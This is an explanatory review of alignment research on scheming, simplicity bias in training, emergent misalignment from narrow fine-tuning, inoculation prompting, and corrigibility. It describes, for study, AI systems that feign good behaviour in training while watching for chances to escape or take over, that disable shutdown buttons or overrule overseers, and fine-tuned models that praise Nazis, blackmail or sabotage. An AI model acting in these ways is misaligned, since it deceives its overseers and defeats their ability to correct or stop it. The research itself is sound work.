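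In one experiment, some networks were trained on 60 handwritten digits and others on the full set of 60,000. Those trained on 60 classified about 67.5% of new digits correctly, compared with 97.7% for those trained on 60,000. The better networks also fit the 60 digits, so training on 60 could in principle have found them. But the region of similar weights that also fit those 60 digits was much smaller around the better networks than around the worse ones. Adding data shrank nearly every region, and shrank those around the worse networks fastest, until the regions around the better networks were the largest left.

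Fan and colleagues trained a network on arithmetic with remainders, continuing long after it fit its examples. The network suddenly began to generalise, an effect known as grokking, while the volume of the region around it steadily shrank. Other studies suggest that such networks end up with a simple algorithm that captures the repeating pattern of remainders. If so, a solution can be a simple program yet occupy little volume, and evidence about one property may not apply to the other.

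If dispositions work like digit classification, the intended disposition might occupy a small region when the training examples cover only a few kinds of situation, and the largest region only once they cover many. Adding examples wouldn't help against a schemer that behaved well on all of them, because they wouldn't shrink its region relative to an honest AI's.

Even the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, has no single preference for simplicity that suits every task. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the transformer's fixed mathematical functions with curves fitted to one task, then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch. The altered transformers learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast as the ordinary transformer, but many did worse than it when trained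 on a different task. The gains on English text and computer code were smaller but carried over better.

A disposition that is simple for one architecture may therefore be complex for another. This matters less for forecasts about current language models, because most of them are transformers, than for claims about AI in general.

### The argument that schemers have simpler goals

Hubinger applied the idea of a simplicity bias to scheming in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He divides an AI into three parts, whose description lengths add up:

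L(AI) = L(knowledge of the world) + L(planning ability) + L(goal)

He assumes that training is demanding enough that any AI that does well needs much the same knowledge and planning ability, so the remaining difference is in their goals. He borrows a comparison from Shlegeris, in which God looks for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already has the same values as God. Martin Luther wants to do what the Bible commands, so he studies it to find out what that is. Blaise Pascal follows it to stay out of hell, but really wants to do something else, such as mathematics.

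An AI like Jesus has to contain the whole training objective, which may be complicated. An AI like Luther needs only an accurate way to locate the objective, but that can be hard to specify too. An AI like Pascal can have any long-term goal, including the simplest one. If developers make the objective more complicated, the first two AIs take longer to describe and the third doesn't. Hubinger concludes that a simplicity bias favours schemers once the objective is complicated enough.

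Carlsmith separates two ways a bias toward simplicity could operate. A simpler goal might take up fewer parameters and free the rest for work that earns reward, or training might favour simple solutions even when they earn no more reward. He finds the first the more compelling reason to think simplicity matters. He also warns that calling schemers simple just because there are many of them only repeats the counting argument.

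### How much a simpler goal would save

A schemer still has to understand honesty, helpfulness and reward to pretend convincingly, so the relevant length is that of the description needed to turn a concept the AI already has into a goal. Carlsmith estimates this by supposing that an AI has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts that could serve as goals, so a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. If each bit takes one parameter and the intended goal is no harder to label than average, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

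But the effect of saving 50 bits depends on which of the two routes matters. Freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would have almost no effect on reward. Under a bias like Solomonoff's, though, every bit saved doubles a program's weight, so 50 bits would favour the schemer's goal by about 10¹⁵ to 1. Carlsmith's labels only illustrate how a network might store goals, and the experiments on volume don't show that training weighs goals in this way.

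As before, scheming would lose this advantage if it needed more than 50 bits of extra machinery. Hubinger argues that it needs almost none, because an AI that can already plan will work out that it should play along with training. On this view, the reasoning takes computing time but no additional parameters. Carlsmith thinks it could take both.

Carlsmith also notes that if training selected very strongly for simple goals, and the path training took didn't affect the result, an AI trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise the amount of hydrogen in the universe. This could happen if that were the simplest long-term goal, even though hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction. One could reply that goals related to the training tasks are simpler for the AI to adopt, but this would also make the intended goal simpler. He concludes that schemers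 probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be quite small.

### The cost of extra reasoning

A schemer must also do extra reasoning. It has to decide to play along in training and check often enough whether it has a real chance to escape or take over. If it also wants to sabotage its developers in the meantime, it must do so without getting caught. Carlsmith thinks the decision to play along is fairly easy for a capable AI. He expects the checking to be harder when developers watch closely and set traps, because the AI must distinguish real opportunities from fake ones.

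He tries to put numbers on the comparison. A network with 1,000 layers might carry out up to 10,000 steps of computation in sequence for each input. If a schemer uses ten of them to decide to play along, that is 0.1% of the computation. He assumes that a simpler goal saves one million parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001%, which is more generous than the figure of 50 parameters. He guesses that the extra computation outweighs the saving in parameters.

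The two percentages measure different resources, and there is no known way to convert one into the other. The calculation also assumes that the AI repeats its reasoning for every input and can't do useful work at the same time. An AI with a memory could decide once and store the conclusion. Carlsmith calls the estimate hazy and thinks both effects could easily be too small to notice amid the noise of a real training run, where a developer's choice of when to stop training might matter more.

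Hubinger agrees that schemers are at a disadvantage on speed, but he describes speed in traditional machine learning as more of a hard limit than a mild preference. A network's size limits how much computation it can do, and a schemer that fits within that limit may face no penalty. Developers could tighten the limit, for example by giving the AI less time, but that would also make it worse at its job.

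Another objection is that networks may favour shallow computations, which take few sequential steps, and outputs that change little when the input changes slightly. A schemer, by contrast, seems to need several steps of reasoning before it acts, and one small sign that an opportunity is real could switch it from cooperation to attack.

Some evidence for the second preference comes from work, cited by Pakman and colleagues, in which networks learn simple, slowly varying patterns before they memorise noise. But that doesn't settle how hard it is to learn a sharp change in behaviour. A capable language model already has to respond very differently to two sentences that differ only by the word "not". The case for a preference for shallow computation is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because each written step gives them another pass through the network. Both preferences remain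 conjectures when applied to scheming.

The premises in this dispute therefore have very different support:

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Some network designs favour functions that generalise, before gradient descent adds anything | Measured in small image classifiers; proved for some simplified networks and disproved for others |
| Training usually lands in large regions | Measured for several image tasks, with exceptions in other tasks |
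| Larger regions generalise better | True of ordinary networks compared with poisoned ones; often false when the amount of data varies |
| A schemer's goal takes fewer bits | Argument and rough estimate |
| Extra reasoning costs a schemer more than its simpler goal saves | Argument and rough estimate |
| A preference for shallow or slowly varying functions works against scheming | Conjecture |

### Whether the route matters

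All these arguments rely on comparing finished AIs to judge which one training would favour. They work best if training has low path dependence, meaning that runs with similar data and methods produce similar AIs whatever happens early on. If path dependence is high, the order in which an AI learns things and chance factors such as the random starting values can determine the result.

Hubinger found evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers who fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data got versions that sometimes generalised alike and sometimes very differently. Reinforcement learning is particularly erratic, and the same setup can succeed in one run and learn almost nothing in the next. Evidence for low path dependence includes networks that grok arithmetic, which end up with the exact rule whatever they did before. Work by Mingard and collaborators,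 which likens training to random draws, also supports low path dependence. Hubinger leaned slightly toward this view but thought both were plausible.

The solutions that training favours may vary from task to task. When Teney and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on some of their algorithmic tasks, accuracy and learning speed varied enormously with the random seed. Most of that variation disappeared when they used an architecture fitted to the task. This suggests that chance matters more when a network's built-in bias poorly matches what it has to learn. It is unknown whether current architectures are well matched to learning good values.

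Agreement on test scores isn't enough to show low path dependence in dispositions. Pakman and colleagues found that the settings that fit the data cluster more tightly around one level of accuracy as the amount of data grows. But models with equal accuracy can still behave differently, as they did in the tests by D'Amour and colleagues.

Hubinger thinks high path dependence would also favour scheming, for a different reason. Early in training, an AI picks up rough goals that correlate with reward, like reaching the end of the level in the coin game. Later it learns how its training works and what its developers want. Training could then correct the rough goals gradually, or replace them with a desire to do what the developers want. But each correction brings a smaller gain than the last, and an AI whose goals are replaced could easily learn a slightly different desire, such as to obey whoever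 sits in a certain chair.

Hubinger argues that there is a shorter route. If training just extends the AI's rough goals into the distant future, the AI has a reason to use everything it knows about its training to score well. Training then puts little pressure on those goals, since they no longer affect the score. He makes an exception for simple objectives such as predicting text, which an AI might adopt correctly before its goals are extended. His argument depends on gradient descent being able to extend the goals easily, and he offers no measurement of that.

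The two versions of the argument predict schemers with different goals. With low path dependence, the AI should have whatever long-term goal is simplest, perhaps one about hydrogen. With high path dependence, its goal should be left over from early training, such as one about gold coins. Developers could prevent scheming by giving an AI good goals before it understands its training only if path dependence is high, because the order of learning must have a lasting effect.

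Path dependence also affects what it means to call a disposition generic. A disposition that appears in 40% of all training runs might appear in 40% of the runs of every setup, depending only on the random seed. A developer who trained five models with one setup would then have about an 8% chance of never seeing it, and could sometimes get rid of it by training again with a new seed. Alternatively, 40% of setups might always produce the disposition, while the others never do. In that case, all five models would have it or all would lack it, the developer would learn nothing from them about other setups, and only changing the setup would get rid of it.

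If nearly all setups and seeds lead to the same disposition, it is generic in the strongest sense, and studying a few models carefully could reveal it. If the order of training stages decides the result, as it may have in part of the trading-ship experiment, a disposition can be generic among recipes with one order and rare among recipes with another. A developer who knew this could choose the order that produces the disposition, which would then be targeted.

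## Whether broad dispositions are easier to learn than narrow ones

Estimates of how simple a schemer's goals would be are rough guesses. Researchers have firmer evidence on the related question of whether a model that learns to do one harmful thing acquires a habit limited to that task or a general tendency to cause harm, because they have trained both versions and compared them.

### Insecure code and general malice

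In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It recommended that AIs enslave humans, gave illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. This effect, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples produces broadly harmful behaviour, is called emergent misalignment.

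Three comparison models didn't develop the broad trait. The first learned from secure code, and the second learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code as the original model, but the users in its training examples had explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Since only the users' requests differed, Betley and colleagues think the difference comes from what the training examples imply about the assistant's intentions.

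The effect doesn't depend on safety training, because a pretrained model with no safety training also developed it. That result is less clear-cut, since the model answered every question with code and the researchers had to embed their questions in a web application. This made it harder to separate general malice from the insecure code the model had learned to write.

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Team member Owain Evans, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, reported that respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that researchers poorly understand the inductive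 biases of language models. The survey is a reason to distrust intuitions about which solution a model will tend to learn, though it measured surprise rather than probability, so it doesn't show how unlikely respondents thought the results were.

### A model that is harmful only about medicine

Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

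Researchers tried to confine the harm to medicine by mixing in good advice on other subjects, but this failed. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Diluting the bad advice 1 to 12 eliminated the general misalignment, but it also left very little of the medical harm, with the model giving bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They succeeded by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects:

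total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

The first term is small when the model assigns high probability to the bad advice. KL divergence, the measure that Scherlis and Belrose used to compare networks, is small when the model's outputs on other subjects stay close to those of the original, and the number λ sets the weight of this penalty. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller λ, some models seemed narrow but showed general misalignment when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to the parameters.

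So the narrow solution exists, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce it. To learn why, Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions on two measures, using three kinds of small add-on to the network, ranging from a single vector to a larger set of adjustable parameters.

A solution is efficient if it achieves a low loss with a small change to the network. The researchers scaled each learned change up and down and recorded the loss on the medical examples at each size, or parameter norm. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger change than the general ones to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher.

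Stability means that the loss stays low when someone disturbs the solution. The researchers replaced each learned change x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

where y is random noise at right angles to x, and ε sets how much of it to add. At ε = 0.6, for example, the new change is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.6 times the noise. If x and y have the same length, so does the result, so the test changes the direction without changing the size. At any given noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

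Finally, the researchers took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical examples. The models became generally misaligned, so the medical examples alone were not enough to keep the solution narrow. Restoring the penalty could eventually make a general solution narrow again.

Ordinary training might have missed a better solution only because of how it adjusts its step size. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by training a model on risky financial advice with five step-size schedules. None produced a much better aligned model at a similar or lower training loss. This supports the idea that the broad solution is the default, at least for this kind of fine-tuning.

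### Why the condition might be costly

The general solution fits the medical examples better, which is odd because a model that specialises in bad medical advice should be at least as good at giving it. One of the researchers suggested, but did not claim to have established, that the narrow model does worse because it has to recognise that a question is medical before it gives harmful advice. If it occasionally fails to, it assigns a very low probability to the training answer, and the loss, −ln p, is very large when p is close to zero.

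Here is an example with invented numbers, treating each answer as a single choice:

| Model | Probability of the bad advice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful about everything | 0.8 every time | 0.22 |
| Harmful only about medicine, condition never fails | 0.9 every time | 0.11 |
| Harmful only about medicine, condition fails 5% of the time | 0.9, or 0.01 when it fails | 0.33 |

The model in the last row assigns the bad advice a higher average probability than the generally harmful model (about 0.86 versus 0.8), but its loss is about 50% higher. With these numbers, the condition has to work more than 97% of the time for a model that uses it to have a lower loss than the generally harmful one.

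One objection is that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. A narrow model could also treat doubtful cases as medical, which would be unlikely to make it praise Hitler. A possible answer is that the narrow model identifies medical questions unreliably early in training, when the general solution already works well. The researchers measured the difference in loss but not how often the model misidentifies questions, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

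In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans offers the simpler hypothesis that training rewards malice in one domain and nothing counteracts it elsewhere. When all 6,000 examples concern medicine, the condition "only if medical" never improves the score, so even a small penalty for including it is enough to rule it out. This can't be the whole explanation, because the broad trait also appeared when five-sixths of the data was good advice on other subjects.

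The preference for unconditional solutions also appears with harmless behaviours. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals for other requests too, although using them only for maths would have fitted the data just as well.

A preference for learning broad dispositions over narrow ones is only weak evidence against scheming, because a schemer would have one goal that leads it to act differently in different circumstances, not a general habit with an exception.

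### Broad malice behind a narrow trigger

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%.

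In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes that were poisonous if and only if they contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

When given the right cue, these models offered harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on subjects unrelated to code or fish. So a disposition can have a narrow trigger and still be broad in content. Soligo and colleagues tried to train a model that was narrow in both trigger and content. They measured their 0% figure on general questions, so it doesn't rule out broader misconduct in response to medical cues.

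Further training on good examples considerably reduces misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models trained only on insecure code and gave them 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the ordinary test and fell to about 0.4% with the coding cue. However, developers who don't know which bad examples were in the training data are unlikely to guess which cue to test.

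### Inoculation prompting

The penalty Soligo and colleagues used requires extra data from other subjects. Developers can instead use inoculation prompting, where they keep the training examples unchanged but add an instruction to show the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues placed the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code example, fine-tuned the model, then tested it without the prompt. The model still wrote insecure code but showed almost none of the broad misalignment.

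The same one-sentence prompt worked for examples of cheating on tests and for a dataset in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes are harmless, but training on them without the prompt also produced some broad misalignment.

Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. On this account, the model can already behave badly when prompted to, so training doesn't need to make it behave badly in general. The loss function shows how this could work. For a single token, training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that token. If the prompt raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and the push falls by about 90%.

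Several tests support this explanation. A prompt that described the insecure code worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention any flaw in the code did not. Researchers also taught a model that Bob speaks Spanish, then added "You are Bob" to examples of Spanish text in capital letters. This reduced how much Spanish the model used later. The same method worked less well for Alice, whom they had taught the model to associate with capital letters, so the explanation is incomplete. Small changes in wording also matter. Prompts that mentioned malice almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code, while prompts that mentioned only being evil were somewhat less effective.

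Inoculation can also create a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on data that tends to make them identify as Hitler when a question has a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked such questions. Inoculation with the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" greatly reduced this rate, but including the same sentence at test time raised it to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters made the models call themselves Hitler in a substantial share of answers.

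Inoculation may work better in the training that companies use. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% during reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning. In their own fine-tuning experiments, both features weakened the trigger without removing it. For example, after GPT-4.1 was trained on obvious lies, it gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time if another model had written the lies, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

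### How far the trait spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a model's harmfulness after fine-tuning varied gradually across prompts, rather than being confined to one area or present everywhere. Before fine-tuning, they averaged the model's internal activity on the training prompts to find the centre of the training data. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that centre. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to the closer prompts.

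Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 means that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. Before fine-tuning, it was about −0.07. The −0.73 figure overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer that gave the best result. Open-ended questions also tended to lie closer to three of the four training datasets, which could account for part of the pattern. The researchers found no such tendency for the fourth dataset, insecure code, so this explanation doesn't work there.

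Li and colleagues also rewrote training examples in a different format while keeping their content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into programming exercises, and had the assistant write a function that returned "out-of-tune recorder solos" as its favourite music. Changing the format reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues had also found more misaligned answers when test questions looked like the training examples. So some of what seems to be a general moral trait depends on whether the model is answering in prose or code.

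These results limit the claim that there is one natural "evil" solution. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets acquired the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues found that in an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice direction from the medical model lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%.

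The models may still share some components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five most important attention heads were the same in every fine-tuned model. Attention heads are the parts of a network that carry information from one position in a text to another, and different models could use the same ones to produce different kinds of misconduct.

Li and colleagues also reject the idea that the models acquire an evil persona. When they merely told four models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged close to zero. But it ranged from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another, so the average is weak evidence about personas in general. The main finding would also fit a persona that appears more readily in familiar contexts.

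In reply to doubts about the effect, Soligo has said that the dispute is partly about definitions. Her team calls misalignment broad when a model trained on bad medical advice also misbehaves on other subjects. By that definition, a trait can be broad and still weaken on subjects further from the model's training data. In Li and colleagues' own tests, models trained on insecure code averaged about 28 out of 100 for harmfulness on a random sample of people's chatbot requests, so their harmful behavior extended well beyond code.

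Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how easily the trait can be reversed. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. As few as 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. The original misalignment did appear in these experiments, which used only one model, so the paper mainly casts doubt on the quick recovery. It also shows that a model can respond to features of the data that researchers haven't thought to control.

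### Which traits, which models and which data

"General malice" may be too coarse a description of what models learn. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misconduct. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data and scored each change as

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

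If deception rises from 50% to 70% of answers, for example, the score is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. The table gives average scores for five of the models:

| Model | All eight kinds | Deception | Sycophancy | Help with mass-casualty weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.176 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
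| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Deception was the easiest trait to induce in most models, though roughly half or more of their answers to these questions were already deceptive. Little else changed in Gemma 4 31B. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged no misaligned answers on the eight standard questions but became more discriminatory. A test designed to detect stereotypically villainous behavior can therefore miss other changes.

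The differences between models are hard to explain. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in about 20% of GPT-4o's answers, 50% of GPT-4.1's and almost none of weaker models', and expected more capable models to be more susceptible. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The two newest models they tested changed least, but one of them, Qwen3.8, has an unusual architecture that the fine-tuning method may barely have affected. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the random seed.

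The choice of data matters at least as much. Language models generated most of these datasets, so Zhang and colleagues also used human-written answers to chemistry questions. The answers with the most downvotes produced broad misalignment, and the most popular answers did too, to a lesser extent. Good answers are unlikely to teach malice, so some of the effect may come from fine-tuning that erodes earlier safety training. But secure code produced no misalignment in the original experiment, and the matched harmless datasets that Domingues and colleagues used had almost no effect.

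Broad misconduct therefore seems to be a generic disposition when a susceptible model is fine-tuned on a single kind of bad answer, with no prompt to explain it and little other data. Developers rarely train a model that way on purpose. They are more likely to mix a few faulty tasks into a large and varied collection, which the evidence suggests produces conditional misconduct instead. In the Anthropic study of reinforcement learning, safety training on conversations likewise removed a cheating model's misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model used tools.

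## Whether complex values can be taught through what a model already knows

Emergent misalignment, in which training on a few thousand bad answers makes a model broadly malicious, suggests that training on a small set of good answers might make a model broadly good. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, saw the finding as very good news for this reason. Developers can't show a model every good action, but a handful of examples might be enough if the model already has a concept of goodness from human text and training only has to direct the model toward it. It would then matter much less that human values take a long time to write down.

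### The length of a pointer

In the *Hamlet* example from Ebtekar and colleagues, whatever specifies the play acts as a pointer to it, and the pointer gets shorter as the reader's background grows (the size of the full text below is approximate):

| What the reader already has | What is enough to specify the play |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the alphabet | The full text, about 180,000 characters |
| A decompression program | A compressed copy of the text |
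| A computer with internet access | A 28-character command that downloads it |
| A memory of the play, or a copy within reach | "Text of Hamlet", 14 characters |

The play itself is equally complicated in every row. If L(x | b) is the length of the shortest description of x for a system that already contains b, the hope is that

L(human values | a model trained on human text) ≪ L(human values | nothing)

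Yudkowsky's claim that values have high Kolmogorov complexity is about how much information it takes to specify them from scratch, but the difficulty of teaching them to a language model depends on how much information must be added to what the model already knows. An Arbital entry similarly suggested that a rule for working out human values from all the available evidence could be much simpler than the values themselves, but added that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for such a rule.

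Storing something doesn't make it easy to point to. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the Library of Babel, from a story by Jorge Luis Borges, which holds every possible 410-page book. Directions to one book would be about as complex as its text, unless the book had a special place, such as on an altar. A language model favours some ideas over others far more than this library does, but its training text contains many moral outlooks, and a pointer has to pick out one.

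Suppose a model treats the intended values as one of about a million equally likely explanations of how an assistant should act. Singling them out then takes about 20 bits of information. If each training example is four times as likely under the intended values as under the alternatives, it supplies 2 bits, so ten examples bring the odds in favor of the intended values to about even, and another ten bring them to about a million to one. But one of the alternatives might be "do whatever a grader would approve of". If graders approve of every example, the examples do nothing to rule this alternative out, however many there are.

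### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had removed much of the old difficulty of specifying complex values. He starts from a Yudkowsky essay about a person whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person asks a genie to get her farther from the building's centre, and the genie throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. In a 2017 talk, Soares used a similar example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

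Barnett observes that GPT-4 generally did what people meant, and could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He distinguishes this from only understanding human values, since an AI that understood them might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 gave judgements that people could read and check, and developers could in principle use such judgements as the function that another system tries to maximise. Barnett concludes that specifying human values is easier than Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger had suggested. In his view, the complexity of value shows only that an AI must learn values instead of having programmers write them out.

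Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger reply that they never expected a powerful AI to misunderstand people, and that the hard part was always making it care. Bensinger had titled an essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". A 2017 research agenda from their institute used the comparison with evolution, arguing that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable don't turn against contraception. On this view, an AI could use knowledge of ethics as it uses knowledge of chemistry, to pursue whatever it wants.

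Barnett agrees that they never predicted misunderstanding, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He argues that they used to think it was hard both to specify those values and to make an AI pursue them. He interprets Bensinger's genie as caring a great deal about the function its programmers wrote and not at all about what they meant by it. Bensinger acknowledges that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become as good with language as GPT-4 so early. In 2010, when someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, Yudkowsky replied that he would try to remember the line.

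Barnett has the stronger historical argument about specification, but as he says, the difficulties that remain matter more. One is that a model that judges ordinary requests well may be a poor target for a powerful optimiser. Suppose the model wrongly gives its highest score to one disastrous plan in a million, and a planner picks whichever plan scores highest. A planner that considers 100 plans has about a 0.01% chance of finding a disastrous one, while one that considers ten million almost certainly will. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand much better than human judgement, and points out that Yudkowsky's own minimum standard is an AI that doesn't kill everyone. That lower standard helps only if the planner doesn't search hard enough to find the model's worst mistakes.

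The other difficulty is motivation. A model that can describe good conduct may still act on something else, just as a historian can explain a religion's commandments without obeying them. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that pretraining on human data now produces models that understand human values "fairly innately". He left a job in AI safety because he expects current strategies to be enough. The claim about understanding is well supported, but current strategies will be enough only if training can also get models to act on that understanding.

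### Whether obedience is a simpler target

Developers could also aim for something less ambitious than human values, such as corrigibility, which means that an AI accepts correction and shutdown even when it disagrees. A corrigible AI needn't have the right views on beauty or fairness, because people can fix its mistakes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that developers also needn't get corrigibility exactly right, since a roughly corrigible AI would help people make it more so. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) starts from a related aim, an AI that follows instructions in situations where it couldn't successfully go rogue. The harder step is to make the AI behave safely in situations where it could.

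Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility conflicts with pursuing goals capably, because an AI that is switched off can't achieve most of its goals. Making the AI value shutdown too doesn't easily solve this.

| Value the agent places on being shut down | What it has reason to do |
|---|---|
| Less than 10 | Disable the button |
| More than 10 | Get people to press the button |
| Exactly 10 | Neither, but it also won't make any effort to repair a broken button |

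Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues studied versions of this problem in 2015 and found no utility function that met all their requirements. One requirement was that the agent pass the shutdown behaviour on to any new systems it built.

Another idea is to make the AI unsure what people value, so that it has a reason to ask. Suppose it gives a plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and its overseers judge plans correctly 95% of the time. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, while asking first has an expected value of 5.5, so the AI asks. Once it has learned enough to be 99.9% confident in the plan, acting is worth 9.98 and asking only 9.49, so the AI acts without asking. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. If the AI is confident but wrong about what is good for people, it will overrule the people who could have corrected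 it.

These arguments apply to an agent that judges every action by the value of its outcome. Training might instead produce an AI that defers to people as a matter of character, as an honest official might leave office after losing an election without first calculating whether the country would be better off. In the earlier calculation about seizing power, this aversion to overriding people would be a large cost c. It is an open question whether the aversion would survive long training for success at difficult tasks.

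Corrigibility may be simpler than human values to define from scratch, but it might be harder for a model trained on human text to learn. As Marks and colleagues noted, that text contains many kind people but very few characters who are comfortable with others rewriting their minds. Evidence on this is thin. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, reports that documents promoting corrigibility never got a model to consent to objectionable retraining, but Claude had slipped an exception for abhorrent changes into the instructions for writing those documents.

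### Training on other people's dilemmas

The best evidence on whether a model's moral knowledge can guide its conduct comes from Kutasov and colleagues. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Using transcripts that resembled these tests and included ethical reasoning, they reduced its misconduct rate from 22% to about 3%, and to about 1% with about 85 million tokens of such transcripts.

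They then got the same result from 3 million tokens of ordinary conversation. In each conversation, a user asked the assistant for advice about a situation where the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. The model trained on this advice also behaved better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on test-like transcripts. This matters more than the smaller dataset, because a model can do well on one test by learning what that test looks like.

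The content of the advice mattered a great deal. To produce it, Claude wrote a user's question and improved it, drafted an answer, then rewrote the answer using the relevant section of the constitution. Misconduct rose from 1% to 19% when the researchers skipped the final rewrite, almost as high as with no such training. It rose only to 2%, within the margin of error, when they skipped improving the questions.

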